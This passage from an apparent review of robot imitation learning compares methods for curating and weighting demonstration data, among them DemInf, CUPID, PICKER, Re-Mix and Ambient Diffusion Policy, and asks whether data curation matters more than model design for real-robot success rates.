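| Task | Share removed | Nothing removed | Random removal | DemInf | CUPID | CUPID plus a quality score | Selection by known labels |
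|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 66% | 36% | 32% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Box | 66% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 84% | 4% | 88% |
| Book | 50% | 44% | 48% | 36% | 84% | 20% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 25 rollouts, so its margin of error is up to 20 points. Even so, filtering demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality did worse than removing them at random on two of the three tasks. DemInf gave lower scores to the demonstrations that pick up the box because they vary more than the ones that slide it, and the policy kept sliding the box. Adding a quality score to CUPID helped on the rope task but made its results much worse on the other two.

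CUPID's 25 rollouts took place under the changed conditions, so it had information that DemInf lacked. This makes the comparison somewhat unequal, but it is also the argument for CUPID, because analyzing the recordings alone could not reveal that the box's weight would shift.

Agia and colleagues also used 300 simulated demonstrations per task in robomimic. On the two-armed task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of them beat the published diffusion policy. Lifting a cube needed only about 15% of the data. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstrations, including those from the weakest operators, lowered the success rate. This conflicts with the gain that Hejna and colleagues found on the same task. One possible reason is that they trained a simpler type of policy, which bad demonstrations may harm more.

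Data selection still helped after pretraining on a large dataset. When Agia and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on the rope and box demonstrations, it did much better with the selected subsets than with the full sets, even though they had chosen those subsets using small single-task policies. A developer can therefore score demonstrations with a small model and use the selected ones to fine-tune a large model.

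### Comparing against a few good examples

In March 2026, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, proposed a method that usually needs no rollouts. The developer supplies 10 to 20 successful demonstrations as a validation set $V$, and trains a policy on all the other data. Each recorded moment then gets the score

$$\max_{(s',a') \in V}\ g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

where $g(s,a)$ is the direction in which training on that moment would push the policy's parameters, scaled to length 1. The score is close to 1 if the moment would push the policy the same way as some moment in the validation set, and about 0 if the two have nothing to do with each other. This is an influence function without the curvature matrix $H$.

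Lee and colleagues score each moment by its best match in the validation set, rather than averaging over the whole set as an ordinary influence function would, because a good example of picking something up is little help in judging how well someone turned a screw. They then average the scores within each demonstration and keep the top $N$ demonstrations. When they selected single moments instead, they got many examples of the grasp and few of the reach towards it. Hejna and colleagues worried about the opposite, that selecting moments would delete the grasps. Both groups solved the problem by scoring whole demonstrations.

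The method has to compute a gradient for every moment in the dataset. To reduce computation, Lee and colleagues compute gradients for only part of the network and compress them, which hardly changed which data was selected in their tests. They assume that the validation demonstrations cover everything the robot must do and come from the same kind of robot. They also assume that a lower prediction error on these demonstrations means a better policy, which is often untrue.

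Lee and colleagues tested their filtering method on a simulated task of moving a can, where 100 of the 200 demonstrations were failures. After they removed half the data, the policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative they tested, which selects recordings that resemble the good ones. On a real robot, 40 of the 100 recordings of grasping a banana were failures. After they removed 40 recordings, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative. They did not compare their method with random removal, DemInf or CUPID.

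These results mostly show that the method can find failed attempts. In the can experiment, 99.4% of the data it kept came from successes, but a person noting each outcome during recording would have done as well. A third experiment, on picking up and placing a banana, is more informative because all 80 demonstrations showed people handling other objects, such as a peach or a packet of gum, and none was an explicit failure. The robot succeeded 93.3% of the time when trained on the best-scoring half, more often than when trained on all 80.

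### Borrowing demonstrations from other tasks

A developer with only a few recordings of a new task often wants to add recordings of other tasks, as in the banana experiment. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale in simulation, selecting 10% to 21% of the demonstrations in pools of 2,114 to 29,732. The methods it compares include *DataMIL*, which fits a model to predict how the choice of training data changes the error on the target task. The *DataMIL* paper had reported consistent gains across more than 60 tasks, including with data selected from Open X-Embodiment.

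| Benchmark and policy | All candidates | Random selection | Quality over Quantity | DataMIL | PICKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-100, Octo-Small | 30.4% | 30.9% | 29.8% | 30.8% | 35.3% |
| LIBERO-100, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 27.9% | 27.6% | 29.1% | 32.9% |
| LIBERO-X, Octo-Small | 12.1% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 18.0% |
| LIBERO-X, SmolVLA | 19.6% | 15.7% | 18.5% | 16.8% | 24.1% |
| RoboCasa365, Octo-Small | 18.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% | 18.2% | 19.5% |

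Quality over Quantity and DataMIL did about as well as random selection. The largest difference was 2.8 points, which is about how much results vary between repeated training runs. On LIBERO-X, Octo-Small reached 16.9% without data from other tasks, and adding such data made it worse unless the data was well selected.

Jeong and colleagues developed PICKER, so they had a reason to want it to do better than the other methods. It runs the pretrained policy on each candidate demonstration and on the target demonstrations, without any training, and compares the policy's errors. A candidate scores well if its situation resembles one in the target task and the policy errs in the same direction in both. Comparing errors matters because similar scenes can require different actions. For the task of putting a book in the back compartment of a caddy, a method that compares images chose 23 demonstrations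 (out of 45) that put the book in the front compartment of the same caddy.

PICKER was also faster, scoring LIBERO-100's 4,500 candidates on one graphics card in 20 minutes. Quality over Quantity took over two hours, and DataMIL took more than eight hours for each of the ten target tasks. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the selection with a different random seed, PICKER's choices overlapped by 90%, while those of the methods that train a model overlapped by 40% to 55%.

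Selection helped far more when the candidates showed the same task but came from operators of different skill. On three robomimic tasks, policies trained on 45 demonstrations that PICKER chose succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for policies trained on 45 random ones. This 17-point gain is twice the largest gain in the table.

### Weighting whole datasets

Developers who pretrain on millions of recordings have usually made coarser decisions, such as how much of each dataset to include. OpenVLA's developers gave DROID a tenth of the training mixture in 2024, then dropped it for the last third of training because the model kept predicting DROID's actions poorly. One suspected cause is bad recordings from loosely supervised operators, but the 7-billion-parameter model may also have been too small, or seen too little of DROID, to learn such a varied dataset.

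Re-Mix, also from 2024, sets the weights automatically. It trains a reference policy first, then looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_k w_k \left[ L_k(\theta) - L_k(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \right]$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on dataset $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The maximisation shifts weight towards the datasets on which the new policy $\theta$ compares worst with the reference, and the minimisation trains the policy on that mixture. Without the reference term, the noisiest dataset would get the most weight, because its loss would stay high however long the policy trained on it. The team then trains the final policy with the weights it has found. On Open X-Embodiment, it reported average gains of 38% over equal weights and 32% over weights that people had chosen.

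Re-Mix needs someone to divide the data into groups in advance, and it can't separate good from bad demonstrations within a group. It also guards against the worst case across the groups, which may not suit a developer with one target. That could be why, in Zha and colleagues' single-task tests, it did worse than collecting equal amounts of data for every factor.

Generalist AI compared eight pretraining datasets for GEN-0. Three outside partners collected the data under instructions that ranged from doing specific tasks (Class 1) to doing anything people liked (Class 3). The company pretrained a model on each dataset, post-trained it on ten sets of long tasks and measured its error in predicting held-out actions. It cites this comparison to support its claim that data quality and diversity matter more than volume.

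The published table can't support that claim, because it doesn't give the size of any dataset. The prediction errors are also close together, with the worst dataset's error 4.6% above the best on dexterity, 3.8% on practical applications and 3.7% on generalisation. No class of data consistently gives the lowest error. One partner's specific-task recordings had the lowest error on generalisation, where one might have expected the do-anything recordings to do best.

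How much a 4.6% difference matters depends on the scaling exponent. If error fell with data at EgoScale's exponent of about 0.16, choosing the better dataset would be equivalent to having about a third more data. At DYNA-2's fitted exponent of 0.018, it would be equivalent to having 12 times as much data.

The differences are larger, up to 13%, on a second measure, reverse KL divergence. It compares a sample of the policy's possible actions with the recorded action, and penalises a policy less for keeping several alternatives open. One partner's Class 2 and Class 3 recordings together gave the worst prediction error on two of the three groups of tasks but the best reverse KL on two. Generalist says that models low on both measures tend to do better in ordinary post-training, while high prediction error with low reverse KL can help later reinforcement learning. If so, the best dataset depends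 on which training the developer plans to do next. The table has no robot trials, so it doesn't show how much these differences affect success rates.

### Cleaning tens of thousands of hours

Most large projects in 2026 have filtered their data with simple rules, which take little compute to run on every recording. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes a dataset of about 60,000 hours, including 50,000 hours of robot recordings left after filtering. The software flags sudden changes in acceleration and long stretches without movement. It also draws the robot over the video in its logged position, and human annotators discard recordings where the drawing doesn't match the real arm. *Green-VLA* (2026) scores recordings for jitter, image sharpness and variety of motion, among other things, before training on over 3,000 hours.

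These filters can remove a modest share of the data. *AtomEgo* (2026) kept 2,659 of about 3,033 hours, a loss of 12%. Filtering at that rate can't do much about a shortage of useful hours, but it may still keep harmful data out of training. *CogACT2* says that redundant or irregular motions can be harmful as well as unhelpful.

Some teams discard only the faulty part of an episode, since a bad joint sensor doesn't affect the camera images. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) excludes individual measurements from training, such as a joint angle that jumps by more than half a turn from its neighbours, or a hand channel that never changes in at least 90% of a dataset's episodes. It drops a whole episode only if the data is corrupt or too short. *Ego4WAM* (2026) keeps first-person clips with unreliable hand motion if the scene is still usable, and uses them to teach the model how scenes change but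 not to teach actions. Its pretraining data comprised 12,000 hours with reliable motion and about 3,000 hours of video alone.

Developers disagree about how clean the motion data has to be. *IronMind* (2026) argues that progress depends on correctly annotated and physically possible hand motions, not on total video hours. *EgoForesight* (2026) checks that the image is clear, that the hands are visible and that the camera isn't moving too much, but leaves errors in the estimated hand positions for the training method to handle. *SiMDex* (2026) filters more strictly for post-training than for pretraining. Its post-training examples are half human and half robot, so a noisy human example counts as much as a real robot demonstration.

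Only a few of these projects measured whether the cleaning helped. *RoboCurate* (2026) generated 10,000 synthetic recordings and removed those whose actions failed a check. The model improved even though it pretrained on less data. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested video without action labels and found that keeping only clips with visible hand activity worked better than adding unfiltered video. Success also kept rising with more hours of usable video, up to the 1,500 hours tested. Choosing clips for more varied scenes, objects or interactions brought no consistent gain when the number of clips was fixed at 200,000.

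### When filtering hurts

Removing bad data also leaves less data, and the regression formula for noisy data shows when that is a good trade. Suppose a share $s$ of the $n$ examples is off by $b$ and a perfect filter removes exactly those. The error falls only if

$$n > \frac{\sigma^2 p}{s(1-s)\,b^2}$$

With 100 parameters, a variance of 1, a bias of 0.2 and 20% bad examples, the threshold above which filtering reduces error is about 15,600 examples. With 10,000 examples, filtering raises the error from 0.0116 to 0.0125. With 100,000, it lowers the error from 0.0026 to 0.00125. Filtering therefore helps most in large datasets, where plenty of data remains afterwards. This fits the pen task, where 60 demonstrations worked better than the best 30. Real filters also discard some good examples, which raises the threshold.

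The formula assumes that good and bad examples show the same situations. If they don't, a filter can delete the only recordings of something the robot has to handle. Suppose the operator drops the item and picks it up again in 20 of 1,000 demonstrations. These recordings are longer and less predictable than the others, so removing the 100 least predictable demonstrations would probably delete all 20. If the policy then drops the item in 5% of its rollouts and can't recover, its success rate can't exceed 95%. Rules that flag abrupt motion carry a similar risk, because an operator who catches a slipping cup also moves abruptly.

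A small number of demonstrations can matter, as in the book task. Only 20 of the 120 showed a book lying on top of the target against a white background, and the robot learned from those not to pull sideways in that setting. DemInf favoured the smoother sideways pulls, and the policy trained on the filtered data did slightly worse than one trained without filtering.

Recoveries are not always worth keeping, though. The lower-quality rope demonstrations included retries and recoveries, and removing most of them doubled the success rate. A retry helps if the policy will make the same mistake, but it can also teach the policy to make that mistake.

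Validation loss may not reveal the damage, because a validation set without drops doesn't test whether the policy can recover from them. Quality over Quantity may likewise give recoveries low scores if none of its 10 to 20 good examples contains one. A developer can guard against this by training another policy on a random subset of the same size and comparing the two in rollouts that include difficult cases such as drops. On the box task, a policy trained on DemInf's selection succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 44% for one trained on a random subset.

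## Whether curation now matters more than model design

*Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of datasets and benchmarks, describes the core challenge as increasingly one of data and evaluation, not model design alone. This supports spending a developer's time on cleaning recordings rather than improving the network that learns from them.

Hochedel and Lalonde came to a similar view after adapting the open model OpenVLA and its successor OpenVLA-OFT to an industrial UR5e arm. Policies that looked promising on recorded data behaved erratically on the robot. Their paper, also titled *Vision-Language-Action Models*, concludes that deployment depends less on extra model capacity than on precise control of the whole pipeline. They blame mismatched coordinate frames, timing and image processing as well as the coverage and quality of the dataset, so part of their problem was engineering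 rather than data curation. They also worked with two closely related models, so their results are weak evidence of how much a very different one would have helped.

### A version of the claim that could turn out false

The claim becomes testable once the budget is fixed. Let $S(d, m)$ be the success rate on a real robot of model $m$ trained on dataset $d$, where $m$ covers the network's structure and size and the method that trains it. A laboratory can spend the same sum on a better dataset $d'$ or a better model $m'$. Curation matters more if

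$$S(d', m) > S(d, m')$$

The costs of data curation and model design are hard to compare. Anyone can copy a published network design almost for free, but recordings of one robot's tasks may have to be made again for the next robot. A larger network also needs more computation every time the robot computes an action. Whether curation matters more may therefore differ between one company and the field as a whole.

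Most studies measure the effect of either curation or model design, but not both. The experiments behind the precision law kept the learning algorithm fixed to isolate the effect of data. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) instead keeps the data fixed. It trains policies with different prediction targets on the same 203 demonstrations for 30,000 updates each, then tests each policy in 20 trials per task.

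Other studies change the data and the model design together. *StarVLA-α* (2026) points out that VLA developers use such different data pipelines and training strategies that it is hard to trace a gain to a particular algorithm. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), the VLAct model succeeded on 72.0% of two-armed trials, compared with 44.0% for its baseline. But VLAct was also trained on more data, because it had extra pretraining on recordings of single-armed robots.

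Minor settings can also obscure the comparison between curation and model design. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, reports that choices such as normalization, which rescales recorded actions to a common range, often mattered more than changes to the architecture or algorithm. A bug in the team's code had applied the wrong scaling to some pretraining examples. In a smaller simulated test, fixing it made little difference under normal conditions but helped when lighting, textures or camera positions changed. The team also warns that many robotics studies use too few trials and may be measuring noise.

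### An experiment that could settle it

A laboratory could test whether curation matters more than model design by preparing three datasets from one large collection of recordings: the full collection, a random third and a carefully chosen third. It would train three different models on each dataset and run the nine resulting policies on the same robots. Comparing the chosen third with the random third would measure the effect of curation for each model, and comparing models trained on the same dataset would measure the effect of design.

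Such a grid needs many rollouts. If policies succeed about half the time, each needs 192 rollouts to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference between two policies to 10 percentage points. Nine policies would need 1,728. Testing whether curation helps one model 10 points more than another would take twice as many, because it involves four noisy success rates instead of two. The laboratory should also train each policy more than once, since two runs with identical settings can differ.

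The Toyota team's 1,800 real rollouts show that controlled comparisons of robot policies are feasible. Its testers didn't know which policy they were running. For each starting position, they ran every policy once, in random order, and used a picture laid over the camera view to put the objects back in the same place. But the team held the architecture fixed to measure the effect of pretraining.

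Public benchmarks now test policies under shared conditions. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 30 policies in a single framework with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones on three robots, using standardised lighting, layout and resets. However, many of those policies come with their own pretraining, so the rankings reflect pretraining as well as model design. The choice of test also affects how much design seems to matter. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six ready-made models and found that their scores differed by only 1.58 points on clean tasks, but by far more when the scene or the wording of the instruction changed.

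### The closest thing to a crossed experiment

No published study appears to test every combination of data curation and model design on real robots. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) comes closest. It introduces DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world-action model that predicts video of the next moments together with the robot's actions. The developers started from a video-generation model and trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation, which they recorded with an AgiBot robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They deliberately recorded varied work instead of many repeats of each task.

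DreamZero and two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and $\pi_{0.5}$, trained on the same recordings with the same batch size and number of steps. Each policy attempted ten familiar tasks in places and with objects it had never seen, for 80 rollouts in total. DreamZero completed 62.2% of the work on average and the best VLA 27.4%, even though that VLA had previously trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. VLAs without that earlier training scored close to zero. On ten tasks missing from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero reached 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%.

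A second set of runs varied the data and the model size.

| Model | Robot data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| World-action model, 14 billion parameters | varied | 50% |
| World-action model, 14 billion parameters | repetitive | 33% |
| World-action model, 5 billion parameters | varied | 21% |
| VLA, at either of two sizes | varied | 0% |

Switching the best policy to repetitive data lowered its score by 17 points, shrinking its network lowered it by 29, and replacing its design with a VLA lowered it by all 50. Model design mattered more than data in this comparison, but the team trained neither the VLA nor the smaller model on repetitive data. The team hypothesizes that a model which predicts only actions needs repeated, consistent demonstrations, so training the VLA on repetitive data is the missing run most likely to have narrowed the gap.

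Some of the benefit attributed to architecture in the table comes from data that somebody else collected. DreamZero's video model learned how scenes change from ordinary video before it was trained on robot data. DreamZero reports that most failures began with a wrong video prediction, which the robot then carried out faithfully, and expects a better video model to produce a better policy directly.

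The larger network was also slow to run. On one graphics processor, a simple version took about 5.7 seconds to compute a movement lasting 1.6 seconds. Several changes to the software and the model, along with newer hardware, cut this to 0.15 seconds.

DreamZero's lead shrank once the models had plenty of task-specific data. After post-training on 33 hours of shirt folding or 40 hours of table clearing, it did about as well as the pretrained VLAs, though it stayed well ahead on fruit packing, which had only 12 hours of data. These comparisons used only ten rollouts per task, but they fit Qianxun's finding that the two designs perform about equally with enough data. Architecture seems to matter most when the robot faces something its training data barely covers.

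### Networks that are too small or start from nothing

After its experiments on rooms and objects, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* kept the pouring data fixed and changed the network. The policy's two main parts are a visual encoder, which turns camera images into features, and an action network, which turns those features into movements.

| Part changed | Small | Medium | Large |
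|---|---|---|---|
| Visual encoder | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Action network | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The larger encoder cut the gap to a perfect score from 0.34 to 0.10. If pouring improved with new rooms at the exponent of about 0.5 implied by the mouse task, matching that gain with more data would take about 12 times as many rooms. Downloading a larger encoder is much less work, although the encoder needs more computing power on the robot.

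The same large encoder scored 0.03 when the researchers trained it from scratch on the robot data, and 0.00 when they froze its pretrained parameters. So size helped only because the encoder had already learned from a huge collection of ordinary images and could then adapt to the robot. As with DreamZero, the design helped by bringing in outside data. Enlarging the action network did not help. Lin and colleagues suspect that the small version could already represent the movements that pouring requires, or that nobody has yet found a design that scales well.

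The simulated ball-rolling task in *The Curse of Precision* had the opposite result. With the standard action network, success stayed low and did not improve predictably with more demonstrations. A power law fit the failure rates poorly ($R^2 = 0.22$), but it fit closely with a network four times as wide ($R^2 = 0.99$). The smaller network apparently could not represent the dynamics of rolling a ball at a distant target, and no amount of curation would have fixed that. Generalist's smallest GEN-0 models stalled in a similar way.

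Even with a larger network, reducing failures could take many more demonstrations. For the smallest target, the failure rate fell with an exponent of 0.07 as demonstrations were added, so halving the failure rate would take about 20,000 times as many. For the largest target, the exponent was 0.50, so halving it would take four times as many. On the peg task, where the standard network was adequate, clearer demonstrations and an extra camera improved performance. A network can be too small to benefit from more or better data, but once it is large enough, the data may limit performance.

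### What GEN-1 can and cannot show

GEN-1 is the most impressive 2026 result on this question and one of the hardest to interpret. The averages Generalist reported in April come from three tasks.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns give a fairly clean test of whether pretraining data helps, because both use the GEN-0 model and only one had pretraining. They don't test whether curating the data helps.

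Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company changed its data, compute and algorithms together. The new algorithms included reinforcement learning from the robot's own experience, human guidance during training and a new way of computing actions. The company describes GEN-1 as more a system than a model.

By a rough calculation, the extra recordings alone would explain only part of the drop in failures from 36% of attempts with GEN-0 to 1% with GEN-1. The dataset grew about 1.9-fold, from 270,000 hours to a little over 500,000. With the exponent of 0.29 from EgoScale's robot scores, that growth would cut failures from 36% to about 30%. Even with the exponent of 0.76 that Wu and colleagues measured for new objects, failures would be about 23%. Unless GEN-1's recordings were much better hour for hour, which Generalist doesn't claim, most of the improvement came from the methods, the compute or their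 combination with the data.

This calculation uses exponents from other robots and treats pretraining hours like other kinds of data. It is also unclear how widely the 99% figure applies, since Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach that level. In one of its demonstrations, a robot packed 100 phones in a row without a mistake, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 97%.

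The improvement in speed is stronger evidence that methods matter. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. Generalist says it can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, which would be hard to achieve just by choosing better demonstrations. The company credits learning from experience, a new way of computing actions, and pretraining on recordings of people moving at natural speed.

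### Learning from the robot's own experience

Reinforcement learning is a third use for the budget, since a policy can also improve by practising.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports one of the clearest results on real robots. Its policy plans by predicting what the camera should see, and reinforcement learning then rewards actions whose outcomes match the plan, using a world model to judge the match. Average success over four tasks rose from 43.4% after ordinary imitation learning to 75.1% after reinforcement learning, compared with 61.4% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Successful trials also became faster on average, though on one task the typical trial took about as long as before and the gain came from fewer long, hesitant trials. Filtering out hesitant demonstrations is meant to reduce the same hesitation, but here reinforcement learning reduced it after imitation training had finished.

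Larger gains come from easier tests or weaker starting points. *SRPO* (2025) raised success on the simulated LIBERO benchmark from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. It scores a failed attempt by how far it progressed relative to the policy's own successes, so the policy can also learn from failures. *World-Gymnast* (2026) lets a policy practise inside a learned world model and reports up to 18 times the performance of supervised fine-tuning on a real robot. If that figure refers to success rates, the supervised policy succeeded at most 5.6% of the time in that case, so the ratio reflects a poor baseline more than a nearly solved task.

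Robots also produce training data as they practice, which blurs the line between curation and model design. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate new training examples for a VLA. *VLAW* (2026) first uses the robot's real attempts, each labeled as a success or failure, to improve a world model. World models trained mostly on successful demonstrations predict success too often, and recorded failures correct this. The improved world model then helps improve the policy, and the cycle repeats.

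A curator for a behaviour-cloning team would rightly discard those failures, but the same recordings are valuable with a training method that can learn from them. Luo's plan to improve robots through deployment depends on such methods, because deployed robots will record many failures.

Some recent systems improve without further training. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the policy's parameters fixed and feeds it a record of its recent attempts and their rewards, which raised success in simulation and on a real robot, including on some unfamiliar tasks. Nie and colleagues put a general AI model, GPT-6 Astra, in charge of the robot's tools. The model works out a strategy from a few demonstrations, checks the result of each step and saves what works. In simulation, their system reached 99.9% on LIBERO and 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered conditions. The agent is slower than an ordinary policy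 on unfamiliar tasks, but it needed neither a curated dataset nor a new robot network. The general model was expensive to train, but the robot team didn't pay for that.

### Design decides which data a model can use

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a recording is good or bad can depend heavily on which model learns from it, so design and curation can't be treated as rivals. The study changed only how the training software selects examples.

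The method builds on the fact that diffusion and flow-matching policies train on recorded movements with varying amounts of added noise. A robot's movements are mostly slow, large changes with a little fast detail, and noise hides the detail first. The network therefore learns where to go at high noise, when only the overall plan is visible, and how to move smoothly and grasp at low noise.

A flawed recording may be wrong only in its overall plan or only in its fine details. Jittery demonstrations have the right plan, so the method uses them only at high noise, which hides the jitter. Demonstrations of the wrong task may still show good grasps, so it uses them only at low noise. To find where high noise begins for a given dataset, the team can train a classifier to tell noisy good movements from noisy flawed ones, and take the lowest noise level at which the classifier fails.

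The most striking test was sorting coloured blocks into two bins, with 50 correct demonstrations and 200 in which the colours went into the wrong bins.

| Training data and method | Blocks placed correctly |
|---|---|
| 50 correct demonstrations only | 61.0% |
| 200 wrong-way demonstrations only | 2.5% |
| Both, mixed in the usual way | 22.7% |
| Both, with wrong-way data at low noise only | 93.3% |

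Whether filtering helps or hurts depends on the training method. A developer using ordinary training would be right to delete the wrong-way demonstrations as harmful, but with the new method, deleting them would lose 32 points.

The team also tested the method on a real robot that had to open a drawer, put objects inside and close it. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations of the task completed 68.2% of it. Adding public data from Open X-Embodiment in the usual way gained only 2% to 3%, and going from 27 public datasets to 48 didn't help further. With the new method, scores rose to about 80% and kept improving as the team added datasets. Training on 150 demonstrations of the task without any public data gave 80.1%. The new method therefore helped about as much as 100 extra demonstrations, although each policy had only 20 trials.

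This is one of the few direct measurements of how much data a design change can replace, and the result depends on the starting point. With 150 demonstrations, the public data added less. The method also needs more compute to train than filtering does, and it doesn't yet handle recordings whose images look different from what the robot will see. Someone still has to decide which demonstrations are good, so the method changes the curator's job without removing it. The speed correction that raised GO-1's score is similar, since it changes how the training software reads the recordings but not the recordings themselves.

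These interactions mean that $S(d', m) > S(d, m')$ can be true for one laboratory and false for another. Each laboratory still has to choose how to spend its budget, but copying a filter from a team with a different model is risky. The Toyota team removed the motionless moments at the start of its simulated demonstrations, the same kind of pause that froze Cowling's robot arm. This improved policies trained on a single task but made the large pretrained model worse, because it more often started a task that nobody had asked for. The team therefore pretrained on the unfiltered recordings and used the filtered ones only for fine-tuning on simulated tasks.
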